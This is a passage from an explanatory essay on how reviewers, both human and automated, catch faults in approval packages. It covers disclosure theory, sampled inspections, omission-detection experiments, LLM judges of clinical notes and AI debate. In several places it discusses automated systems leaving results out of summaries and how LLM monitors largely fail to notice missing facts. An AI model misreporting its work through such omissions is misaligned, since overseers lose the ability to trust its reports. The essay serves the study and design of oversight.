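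Suppose a supplier knows the quality of its product, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The supplier can prove the figure to a buyer or say nothing, but cannot lie. If the buyer assumes that a silent supplier's product is average, a 3, then suppliers with a 4 or a 5 will prove it. The remaining silent suppliers have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a supplier with a 3 will now prove it too. The average then falls to 1.5, so a supplier with a 2 will do the same. Only a supplier with a 1 has nothing to gain by proving its quality, so a sceptical buyer can treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

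An approver following this reasoning would refuse any change whose summary omits a result that the summary of a good change would include. If everyone expected this, authors would disclose all but the worst results even without a rule requiring it.

The argument holds only under several conditions, though. The author must know the fact, be able to prove it easily and be unable to get away with a false statement. The author must also want approval whatever the fact turns out to be, since an honest engineer who reports bad results would break the pattern of silence. The reader must know that the author knows, and must think to ask the question. At San Onofre, a reader could infer nothing from silence about in-plane vibration, because designers across the industry did not consider it. Even when these conditions hold, readers must be as sceptical as the theory assumes, which experiments can test.

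*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines the case where an author may not know a fact and cannot prove that they don't know it. If the author is silent, the reader can't tell whether they are hiding a bad result or have no result.

Suppose that one change in ten would stop the pump from starting on backup power, and that developers who test for this report a good result in their summary but leave out a bad one. If every developer runs the test, a change whose summary does not mention it must be faulty. If 90 per cent run it, the chance that such a change is faulty is only 53 per cent, because in every 100 changes the summaries that omit the test cover all ten faulty changes and nine sound ones that nobody tested. If half of developers run the test, the chance is 18 per cent. If nobody does, it is 10 per cent, the same as before the approver read the summary.

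When some authors have no test results, others can also hide poor results by staying silent. Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an author has a score half the time, and authors want the approver to expect as high a score as possible. An author with a score of 30 gains by staying silent, because the approver will think there may have been no test. Silence benefits only authors whose scores are below what the approver would expect from a silent author, which works out at about 41. Those authors stay silent, whereas nearly all authors would disclose if everyone had a score.

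An automated system can easily fit Dye's case, because it may never have run the generator test and so have no result to leave out. It may also drop a result to keep the summary within a length limit, not to win approval. Silence would then carry even less information than in Dye's model, where authors are predictable in what they choose to withhold.

Dye's result depends on authors being unable to prove that they don't know something, and an organisation can often change this. A complete log of the system's tests would show whether a generator result exists. So would a form with a box for each power source, if somebody could verify the entries. The approver could then refuse a change because a test is missing, without guessing why the summary doesn't mention it.

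### Checking a sample

Few organisations can open the source record for every change, so inspectors often examine a sample. Suppose that 2 per cent of approval packages are faulty and an inspector picks 35 at random, the number in the NRC's 2009 inspection of San Onofre. The chance that all 35 are sound is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 per cent, so the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty package is about 51 per cent.

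The inspector still has to recognise the fault. The chance that she finds at least one falls to 30 per cent if she recognises half of the faults she encounters, and to 13 per cent if she recognises a fifth. At San Onofre, the steam generator package was in the sample and still passed.

The inspector would need to sample 149 packages instead of 35 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty package. If she recognises only half of the faults, she needs 299 for the same chance of finding one. Finding one faulty package is also much easier than finding them all. At a 2 per cent fault rate, 58 of the 2,900 packages are faulty, and a random sample of 35 would contain fewer than one of them on average.

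A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the process works. If 8 per cent of all packages were faulty, an inspector who never missed a fault would still find none in a sample of 35 about one time in 20. An inspector who recognised only half of the faults would find none equally often if about 16 per cent of packages were faulty. Inspectors are more likely to find faults if they choose the packages that look riskiest, but the sample then no longer gives a fair estimate of the overall fault rate.

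An inspector who reviews only a sample of changes can spend days on one that the original approver had to handle in an hour, so she has time to open the test logs and calculations or look at the equipment.

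## Experiments on noticing what a document leaves out

To notice that a summary omits a fact, a reader must know something beyond the summary, and approvers usually do. An engineer knows that pumps may have to run on a generator, and a doctor knows the signs of a blood clot. Experiments can test whether people use such knowledge when nothing in the summary prompts them to.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

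A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use them to estimate how likely a system is to fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that will not start and asked them to estimate what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. The tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems.

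Some participants received the complete tree, and others received a version without three of the named branches. In the shorter version, failures from the missing branches belonged under "all other problems", so anyone who noticed the gap should have given that category a much higher figure.

People with the complete tree put about 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". When the tree lacked the starting, ignition and vandalism branches, the figure should have been about 47 per cent, but participants gave an average of 14. Another group, whose tree lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, gave 23 per cent when the figure should have been about 61. The participants allowed for about a sixth of the missing failures in one tree and just over a quarter in the other. They spread most of the rest over the branches they could see. In the tree without a starting system,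 for example, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

Experienced car mechanics did little better. They had surely seen plenty of faulty starters, so they knew the missing causes, but the diagram did not bring those causes to mind. A box marked "backup power" on a form would remind the engineer of the generator.

Part of the shift may have been reasonable. A person who cannot find a branch for a faulty starter might file it under the battery, and might also assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested these explanations against a simpler one, that people underestimate causes they do not readily think of. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was and, separately, had people list causes themselves and sort causes into branches. They concluded that how easily causes come to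 mind is a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguous branches can make the problem worse.

The participants estimated frequencies rather than deciding whether to approve something. But an approver reading a summary is in a similar position, because she also starts from someone else's list of what matters.

### Readers who do not suspect silence

Nobody in the fault tree experiment stood to gain from the missing branches, but a developer who wants a change approved may well gain from leaving out a bad result. Readers who know this have a reason to be suspicious. According to the disclosure argument, enough suspicion would force authors to reveal almost everything.

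Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. A sender knew a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld. The senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were accurate.

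Senders can gain from silence when receivers guess too high. Suppose that senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and that both numbers are equally common. The best guess after silence is then 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, senders with either number do better by continuing to hide it.

Receivers were not sceptical enough when they lacked repeated feedback. Approvers usually lack it too, and the engineer may never learn about the missing generator test. Seeded faults could provide quicker feedback, but some of them would have to be omissions, and someone would have to tell her afterwards what had been left out.

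The game was also easier than real approval, because receivers knew that a number existed and that the sender knew it.

### Do doctors miss omissions more often than false statements?

Neither experiment tested working professionals on the kind of document they approve in their jobs. Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*. They gave 18 messages from fictitious patients to 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the doctors could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained planted faults.

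Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the faults. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's illness as a stomach bug when the child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study. Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits, and only one of the 20 corrected all four faulty drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90 per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 per cent that they were safe to use.

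Researchers disagree on what this and similar work shows about omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) interpret Biro's results as showing that doctors catch omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. In *For the Record*, a review of AI note-taking for dentists and other clinicians, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write that omissions "may be particularly difficult to identify" because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

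Biro's results fit the claim of similar rates, but the sample of 20 doctors is far too small to establish it. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with each fault. Five caught the ketoacidosis, so 15 missed it, and the overall average then implies that about 13 missed each of the other three faults. By this estimate, doctors missed about 70 per cent of the omissions and 65 per cent of the misstatements, a difference that comes entirely from two doctors on one draft. Five catches among 20 doctors are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 11 to 47 per cent.

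The two omissions also involved more than missing information. A doctor could object to the ketoacidosis draft because it contained wrong advice about a stomach virus. The doctors also had the patient's message, which included the symptoms. This put them in a better position than an engineer who has no log and whose summary omits the generator.

The evidence for the opposite view is also thin. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulation studies and give a plausible reason, but they do not report separate catch rates for omissions and false statements. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Chart Review*, state that "missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations" (false statements that an AI system makes up). They collected comments from ten doctors on 147 AI summaries of patients' records, but did not test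 this claim. The comments included 46 reports of missing information and five of false or invented information.

That count suggests that omissions were the more common fault, or at least the one doctors noticed and complained about more often. We can't tell from it what share of omissions the doctors caught, because nobody counted the ones they overlooked. At least some of the commenters had seen the source record. One doctor pointed out that a patient's kidney transplant assessment was in the notes but not in the summary.

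Fox and colleagues also cite other studies of human readers. In a 2026 study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4 per cent of omissions. In another study, by Shen and colleagues, 12 radiologists checked reports for missing words and caught between 42 and 92 per cent of them, with an average of 61.8 per cent. A missing word is much easier to notice than a missing finding because it often makes the sentence read oddly.

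These studies show that people overlook many omissions, often most of them. They don't show whether people overlook more omissions than false statements, because the tasks differ too much and the only direct comparison used only four drafts. A proper test would delete a fact from some copies of a document and alter the same fact in others, then count how often readers noticed each change. Fox and colleagues did this on a large scale, but with machines as the readers.

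### Five hundred pairs of clinical notes

Hospitals and clinics increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Checking every draft by hand would use up much of the time saved, so companies often use an "LLM judge", a second language model that compares the note with a transcript and reports problems. The judge's verdict may then become part of the evidence given to a human approver.

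*AbsenceBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) had already given reason to doubt that language models notice missing text. It tested models by giving them an original document and an edited copy. The models scored between 86.2 and 99.5 per cent on F1, a measure that rewards finding the changes and penalises false reports, when text had been inserted, but the score fell by 56.9 per cent on average when text had been deleted. Fu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model computes which parts of its input to give weight to, and a deletion leaves no text to weight. The models did much better when a marker showed where text was missing. They dated from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the difference between insertions and deletions may be out of date.

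Markers would not help a reviewer of real notes, because somebody would have to know where the gaps were before marking them. Fox and colleagues therefore tested a more realistic task, in which the judge gets the transcript and one note and must decide whether anything is wrong. They built 500 pairs of notes on acted or invented consultations, each made up of a clean note and a copy with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

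To build the pairs, Fox and colleagues listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the doctors' notes to match. They did not treat the original notes as correct because AI models that audited 98 such notes against the transcripts found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

Deleting a fact meant removing every trace of it, but about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

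The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting as half. A judge guessing at random would score 0.5.

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge based on a GPT model. They varied whether it checked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. The versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts. On omissions they scored between 0.50 and 0.63, so even the best version was not much better than guessing.

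Results were even worse when the judge saw only one note, as it would in real use, with no clean copy for comparison. The best-scoring version flagged 8.3 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of clean notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Telling the judge to look for missing information mainly made it flag more notes of every kind, without making it much better at telling good notes from bad ones. In the simplest version, the instruction raised the share of omissions flagged from 9.6 to 40.3 per cent, but it also raised false alarms on clean notes from 8.9 to 31.8 per cent.

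The judges in these tests had to answer briefly, without reasoning first. When one version was allowed to reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged about 20 per cent of notes with omissions and only 2 per cent of clean ones. A judge's performance on a single note therefore depends on the model and its settings. The gap between the two kinds of error persisted, however, with Gemini scoring 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.68 on omissions.

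### Turning a gap into a list of questions

Fox and colleagues found that judges improved when they replaced the general question "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. The general question is hard because it does not indicate where to look, while a specific one such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" is much easier.

Their checker first has a model read the transcript, without seeing the note, and list the medically important facts. It then removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by importance. Next, a model checks whether each remaining fact is in the note. If a fact graded "critical" is missing, the checker flags the note and names the fact.

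A second method puts much the same procedure into one long instruction. A program produced it by repeatedly rewriting a judge's instructions and keeping the versions that scored better. On its own, the program arrived at the steps of listing the facts first and then checking each one. The instruction became useful only when Fox and colleagues gave the model enough room to carry out the steps.

| Method | Discrimination, added or altered facts | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
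|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge giving a score | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best judge answering yes or no | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Staged checker | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single long instruction | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods did better when the missing fact was critical. The staged checker flagged 39.7 per cent of these notes, and the long instruction flagged 58.9 per cent. But the long instruction produces only a score, so a doctor still has to find out what is wrong with a flagged note. The staged checker gives the doctor a specific fact to look up, but it costs 45 cents a note instead of 5.

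Suppose that 20 of every 100 notes contain an omission. At these rates, the staged checker would flag about seven notes, five of them correctly, which would be useful. But 15 of the 93 unflagged notes (16 per cent) would also contain an omission, compared with 20 per cent of all notes before the check. An approver therefore could not take the absence of a flag as proof that a note was complete.

Giving a judge a list of facts accounts for less than a third of the improvement in detecting omissions, and requiring an answer for each fact accounts for the rest. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for a single score, its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on one set of pairs. When a model had to answer "present" or "absent" for every fact, the figure reached 0.79. Something similar may be true of paper checklists, where a person can read the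 list and sign at the bottom without considering each line, but this experiment did not test people.

How the checker combines the answers also matters. A typical note had about 38 facts on its list, so losing one, even a critical one, barely changed the overall percentage. Clean notes contained 95.3 per cent of their facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 per cent. On one set of notes, a cut-off based on this percentage caught 7.6 per cent of omissions. The rule about critical facts used the same answers and caught 20.6 per cent, with no more false alarms.

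None of this works without the source record, because a list that the model took from the note would lack the same facts as the note, and every item would pass. The checker is likewise limited to what the transcript contains. Applied to the pump's test log, it could catch a failed test that the summary left out, but not a generator test that nobody ran.

In 57 of the pairs, the fact was missing from its main place in the note but was fully restated elsewhere, usually under another heading. The staged checker flagged none of these, and the long instruction flagged four. A doctor who looks for an allergy under "allergies" may not read the rest of the note, though the fact is arguably not missing. The staged checker is also poor at detecting false statements, because an invented fact does not remove any item from the list. Its users would need a separate check for those.

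Real notes were also messier than the constructed ones. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. The staged checker flagged 51.7 per cent of notes with a known omission, but also 22.4 per cent of notes in which an earlier panel of models had found nothing. The long instruction flagged 85.1 and 44.2 per cent respectively. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the panel missed. Resetting the long instruction's cut-off reduced false alarms to 5.2 per cent, but also reduced the share of omissions flagged to 32.2 per cent. An organisation would therefore need to test such a checker on its own documents before relying on it.

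Fox works for Composo, a company whose own judge was among those tested, and the physician who checked the work co-wrote the study. In all ten cases where the staged checker and the best ordinary judge disagreed, the physician sided with the staged checker, without knowing which had given which verdict. This is encouraging, but ten cases is a very small sample.

### Learning what belongs in a summary

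A consultation transcript is short enough for a model to list its important facts. The notes from a hospital stay can run to hundreds of sentences or more, and most of them do not belong in a summary, so a checker that reported every absent sentence would be useless.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used clinicians' past decisions to work out which sentences in a patient's record matter. They took the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, containing 2.9 million sentences, and the summaries clinicians had written at the time. They used a language model to label whether the clinician's summary included the content of each sentence in the notes, then trained a smaller model to predict this from the sentence and the rest of the record.

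For a new admission, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the patient's record by how likely a clinician would be to include it in a summary, and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and OmitEHR reports those it does not cover as possible omissions. A check takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents, because the expensive model reads only 100 sentences of the record, however long it is.

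Lin and colleagues tested OmitEHR on 25 AI-written summaries and compared it with a pipeline that used a general language model to judge the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions from each system, without knowing which system had produced them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten as clinically meaningful, compared with 3.3 of the other pipeline's ten.

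These summaries therefore had several meaningful gaps each, and OmitEHR's list would give a doctor specific sentences to check. But the test measured how many of the reported omissions were real and didn't count those the system missed, so the figures are not comparable with Fox and colleagues' detection rates. The test was also lenient, because one clinician's agreement was enough to count an omission as real. Each reported omission came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made it seem more important, although this applied to both systems.

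OmitEHR's standard is what clinicians included in the past, which is a reasonable guide to what other clinicians will want to know, but the system may also learn their habits of omission. This is a concern because missing facts were the most common discrepancy in the larger of the two collections of doctors' notes that Fox and colleagues audited. Similarly, at San Onofre, a model trained on old design reports would have learned not to expect any discussion of in-plane vibration, because those reports left it out.

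### When the reviewer cannot read the source

Both checkers read the source record for the reviewer. Researchers have also tried giving the reviewer an argument about the record. In written critique, a model points out flaws in a piece of work. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Researchers hope that a person can judge an argument about a document she lacks the time or expertise to read.

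In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of short passages. Those who were also given a model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. However, they could check the critiques against the passages.

The early debate experiments used stories of several thousand words, each with a difficult question and two possible answers. The judge saw the question and answers but not the story, which the debaters could read and quote. In several of these experiments, software confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

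Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short written arguments for each side did not help people choose the right answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used longer exchanges between human debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they had a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had only the question and the answers.

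The single adviser is like the system that changes the pump software and then writes the summary. Both have read everything and argue for one conclusion, and nobody with the same access contradicts them.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which they already had opinions. Judges who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were between 4 and 10 per cent more accurate than those who heard only one adviser. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics, who started out with more of the claims wrong. This matters for approvals because some reviewers also start with a mistaken belief, such as that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

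In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking facts with an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it. A critic that quotes the relevant line of a test log may therefore be safer than one that labels a summary misleading.

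In these debate experiments, the judge always had a definite question and two answers, one of them correct. The experiments did not plant omissions and count how many the judges caught. The engineer's problem is that nobody has asked about the generator. A debater assigned to argue against the change could raise it and point out that the log contains no test of it.

An opposing debater can point out a gap in a summary only if it notices the gap, and language models are weak at this. Fox and colleagues report a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which models criticised lists of answers with planted defects. A model working alone caught items that did not belong six to seven times as often as it caught missing items. An opposing debater might do better if it first listed what the source contained and what a complete set of tests would include, then checked the summary against both lists.

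## Experiments on checking a machine's advice, alone and in pairs

A radiologist who gets advice from an AI system usually also has the mammogram, so she can check the advice against it at any time, unlike the engineer who has only a summary. Experiments on tasks like hers test whether people use the evidence they have once a machine has given them an answer.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a BI-RADS category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

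Radiologists with the image on the screen chose the right category less often when the suggestion was wrong than when it was correct. Accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

The falls in accuracy in the mammography figures probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. A radiologist who would be right 60 per cent of the time unaided might score 80 per cent with correct advice and 20 per cent with wrong advice, a fall of 60 points, although the wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 40. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice still made them significantly less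 accurate than they were with no advice.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the suggestions did not come from a real AI system, that clinical systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers.

Experience may protect people more than the mammography results suggest. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which falsely indicated an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks, but in only seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The study had only nine readers, so this could reflect a few unusually resistant people.

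An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, but it suggests that reviewers can miss a fact that is plainly available in the source record when a machine's advice omits it.

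### Doctors and language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to question than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested this with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions or ignore them. For half of them, the suggestions in three cases contained serious planted errors.

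The physicians who received the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately, although they were free to ignore the advice. As Sánchez points out, everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that training did not prevent the effect, but training may still have reduced it. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial used ChatGPT-4o, which is now well behind the best systems. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but its greater accuracy could give doctors more reason to stop checking.

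Showing reviewers the model's reasoning does not reliably help them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who had received a misleading answer did no better after they also saw the reasoning behind it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation that points to a specific line of a test log would meet that condition, but a persuasive paragraph about a rare blood disease probably would not.

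The same paper cites evidence that people rely on a machine less if they have to decide before they see its answer. Deciding first resembles independent verification, with the machine as the other checker. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so a colleague's answer may mislead a second checker much as a machine's does.

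### Two people in a simulated cockpit

Adding a second person is the usual remedy for one person's inattention. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments that tested whether this remedy works against automation bias.

The first experiment measured the strength of the bias in people working alone. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to follow a moving target, watch gauges and respond when they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. All eighty could see the gauges and map, and those with the aid knew that it could be wrong but that these instruments were always right.

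On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students who never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

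The students underestimated the aid, which announced 94 per cent of events when they thought it announced about 81 per cent. They relied on it anyway, so warning people that a machine is fallible may do little by itself to reduce their reliance on it.

The second experiment compared 48 students flying alone with 48 two-person crews. Both crew members were responsible for watching the instruments, but the pilot pressed all the buttons and the co-pilot also solved multiplication problems. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the same conclusion.

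Finding no difference does not prove that there was none. But if two people had each independently missed about 31 per cent of the unannounced events, a crew would have missed only 0.6 of the six on average, and an experiment of this size would very probably have detected so large an improvement. The co-pilot's arithmetic may explain part of the result, though co-pilots in real aircraft also have other work. A companion simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

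Skitka also tested three kinds of training. Students who learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. This makes some sense, because a reminder in a message can prompt people to check that message, but the aid sends no message when it misses an event.

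### Inspecting after a robot or a colleague

At an approval gate, the second person usually starts from finished work, whereas two people in a cockpit watch at the same time. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied sequential checking with 42 students who looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which they believed an industrial robot had already marked the defects.

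Students moved a mouse over the blurred images to sharpen a small area at a time, which let the researchers record where the students looked and for how long. The robot marked the first 240 boards without error but missed five defects in the last 80. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3, so the miss rate rose from 15 to 34 per cent.

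Both groups had uncovered about the same area and spent about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working after the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If this is right, a log showing that an approver opened every page and spent ten minutes on them would not prove that she had checked anything. However, the difference was one defect per person in a small sample, so the experiment needs repeating.

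*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) used a similar task to study human pairs. People searched noisy images for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, among harmless Fs. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks, and both worked about as hard as people inspecting alone. People alone found 40 per cent of the targets, while pairs found 71 per cent between them.

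In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a first inspector. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, although targets kept appearing. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But second inspectors did not differ significantly from people working alone in time spent or targets found. Pairs again did much better than individuals.

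This result is encouraging for two-person checks because it shows that people keep searching when they know about a colleague. It does not show that they would resist the colleague's mistakes. The computers were not really connected, and Cymek calculated each pair's score afterwards by combining two people's results. When the marks stopped, second inspectors had no wrong answer in front of them to agree with.

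In other studies that Cymek reviews, how carefully the second person checked seemed to depend on the first checker's reliability. People spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the earlier reviewer was less reliable. In a simulated chemical plant, second inspectors with a reliable partner also checked much less, but only if they could see the partner's ratings.

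### Double-checking medicines

Simulations with nurses come closer to real work because the participants are qualified and the errors are familiar. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that two nurses caught more planted errors than one, though many still went unnoticed. According to NursingCenter (2019), pairs were better at catching the wrong vial, but their advantage in catching errors in weight-based doses was not statistically significant.

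Pfeiffer (2020) gives a reason to treat these errors differently. A nurse can find a wrong vial by comparing its label with the prescription, but if the prescription itself is wrong, she has to question it using what she knows about the patient.

In a larger randomised trial, published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals carried out simulated medicine rounds with 640 chances to catch an error. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3 per cent of the errors, and pairs making independent checks caught 77.7 per cent. The gain came entirely from nurses with at least five years' experience. Less experienced nurses did slightly worse in pairs, though that difference could be due to chance.

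The table compares the results with what two checkers would achieve if each missed errors at the solo rate and their misses were unrelated.

| Task | One checker caught | Two would catch if independent | Two caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter search, first inspector's marks hidden | 40% | 64% | 71% |
| Letter search, after the marks stopped | 36% | 59% | 67% |
| Medicines, all nurses | 66% | 89% | 78% |
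| Medicines, experienced nurses | 63% | 86% | 83% |
| Medicines, less experienced nurses | 73% | 93% | 67% |

The letter-search pairs did as well as independent checkers, which is unsurprising because they never interacted. The nurses, however, worked in the same room. For nurses as a whole, the result corresponds to a dependence of about one-half, THERP's high level, even though the procedure called for independent checks. Some of this dependence may reflect reduced effort rather than shared mistakes. Less experienced nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They apparently relaxed when they expected a second check, which Swain and Guttmann doubted people do.

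The second check also took about five extra minutes for each set of medicines, which gives people under pressure a reason to skip it. Some do so even in simulations. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), hospital staff gave an opioid in a room full of planted errors, and performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check.

These trials do not directly compare independent checks with primed ones. Cymek cites a mammography study that did. In that study, detection was marginally better when the second radiologist could not see the first one's result, but there were slightly more false alarms. This is weaker support for hiding the first answer than one might expect from the theory.

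The second checker's instructions may matter more. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes a 2010 simulation in which nurses acting as second checkers caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 per cent with one that told them to verify the patient's identifiers. Skitka's general reminder to verify had no such effect.

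### Why people miss rare faults

People generally miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, as the factory inspectors did in the results Swain and Guttmann used. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with images that resembled X-rays of luggage.

One cause is that people stop searching sooner when there has nearly always been nothing to find. Another is that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a fault, which can be rational. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion varies from change to change along a bell curve, and averages two standard deviations higher for faulty changes than for sound ones. She refuses any change that raises her suspicion above a threshold.

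If half of all changes are faulty, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold midway between the two averages, and she misses 16 per cent of the faults. If only 2 per cent are faulty, the best threshold is much higher and she misses 83 per cent of the faults, although her ability to tell good changes from bad is the same. With the higher threshold she makes about two mistakes in every 100 changes. With the midway threshold she would make 16, nearly all of them refusals of good changes.

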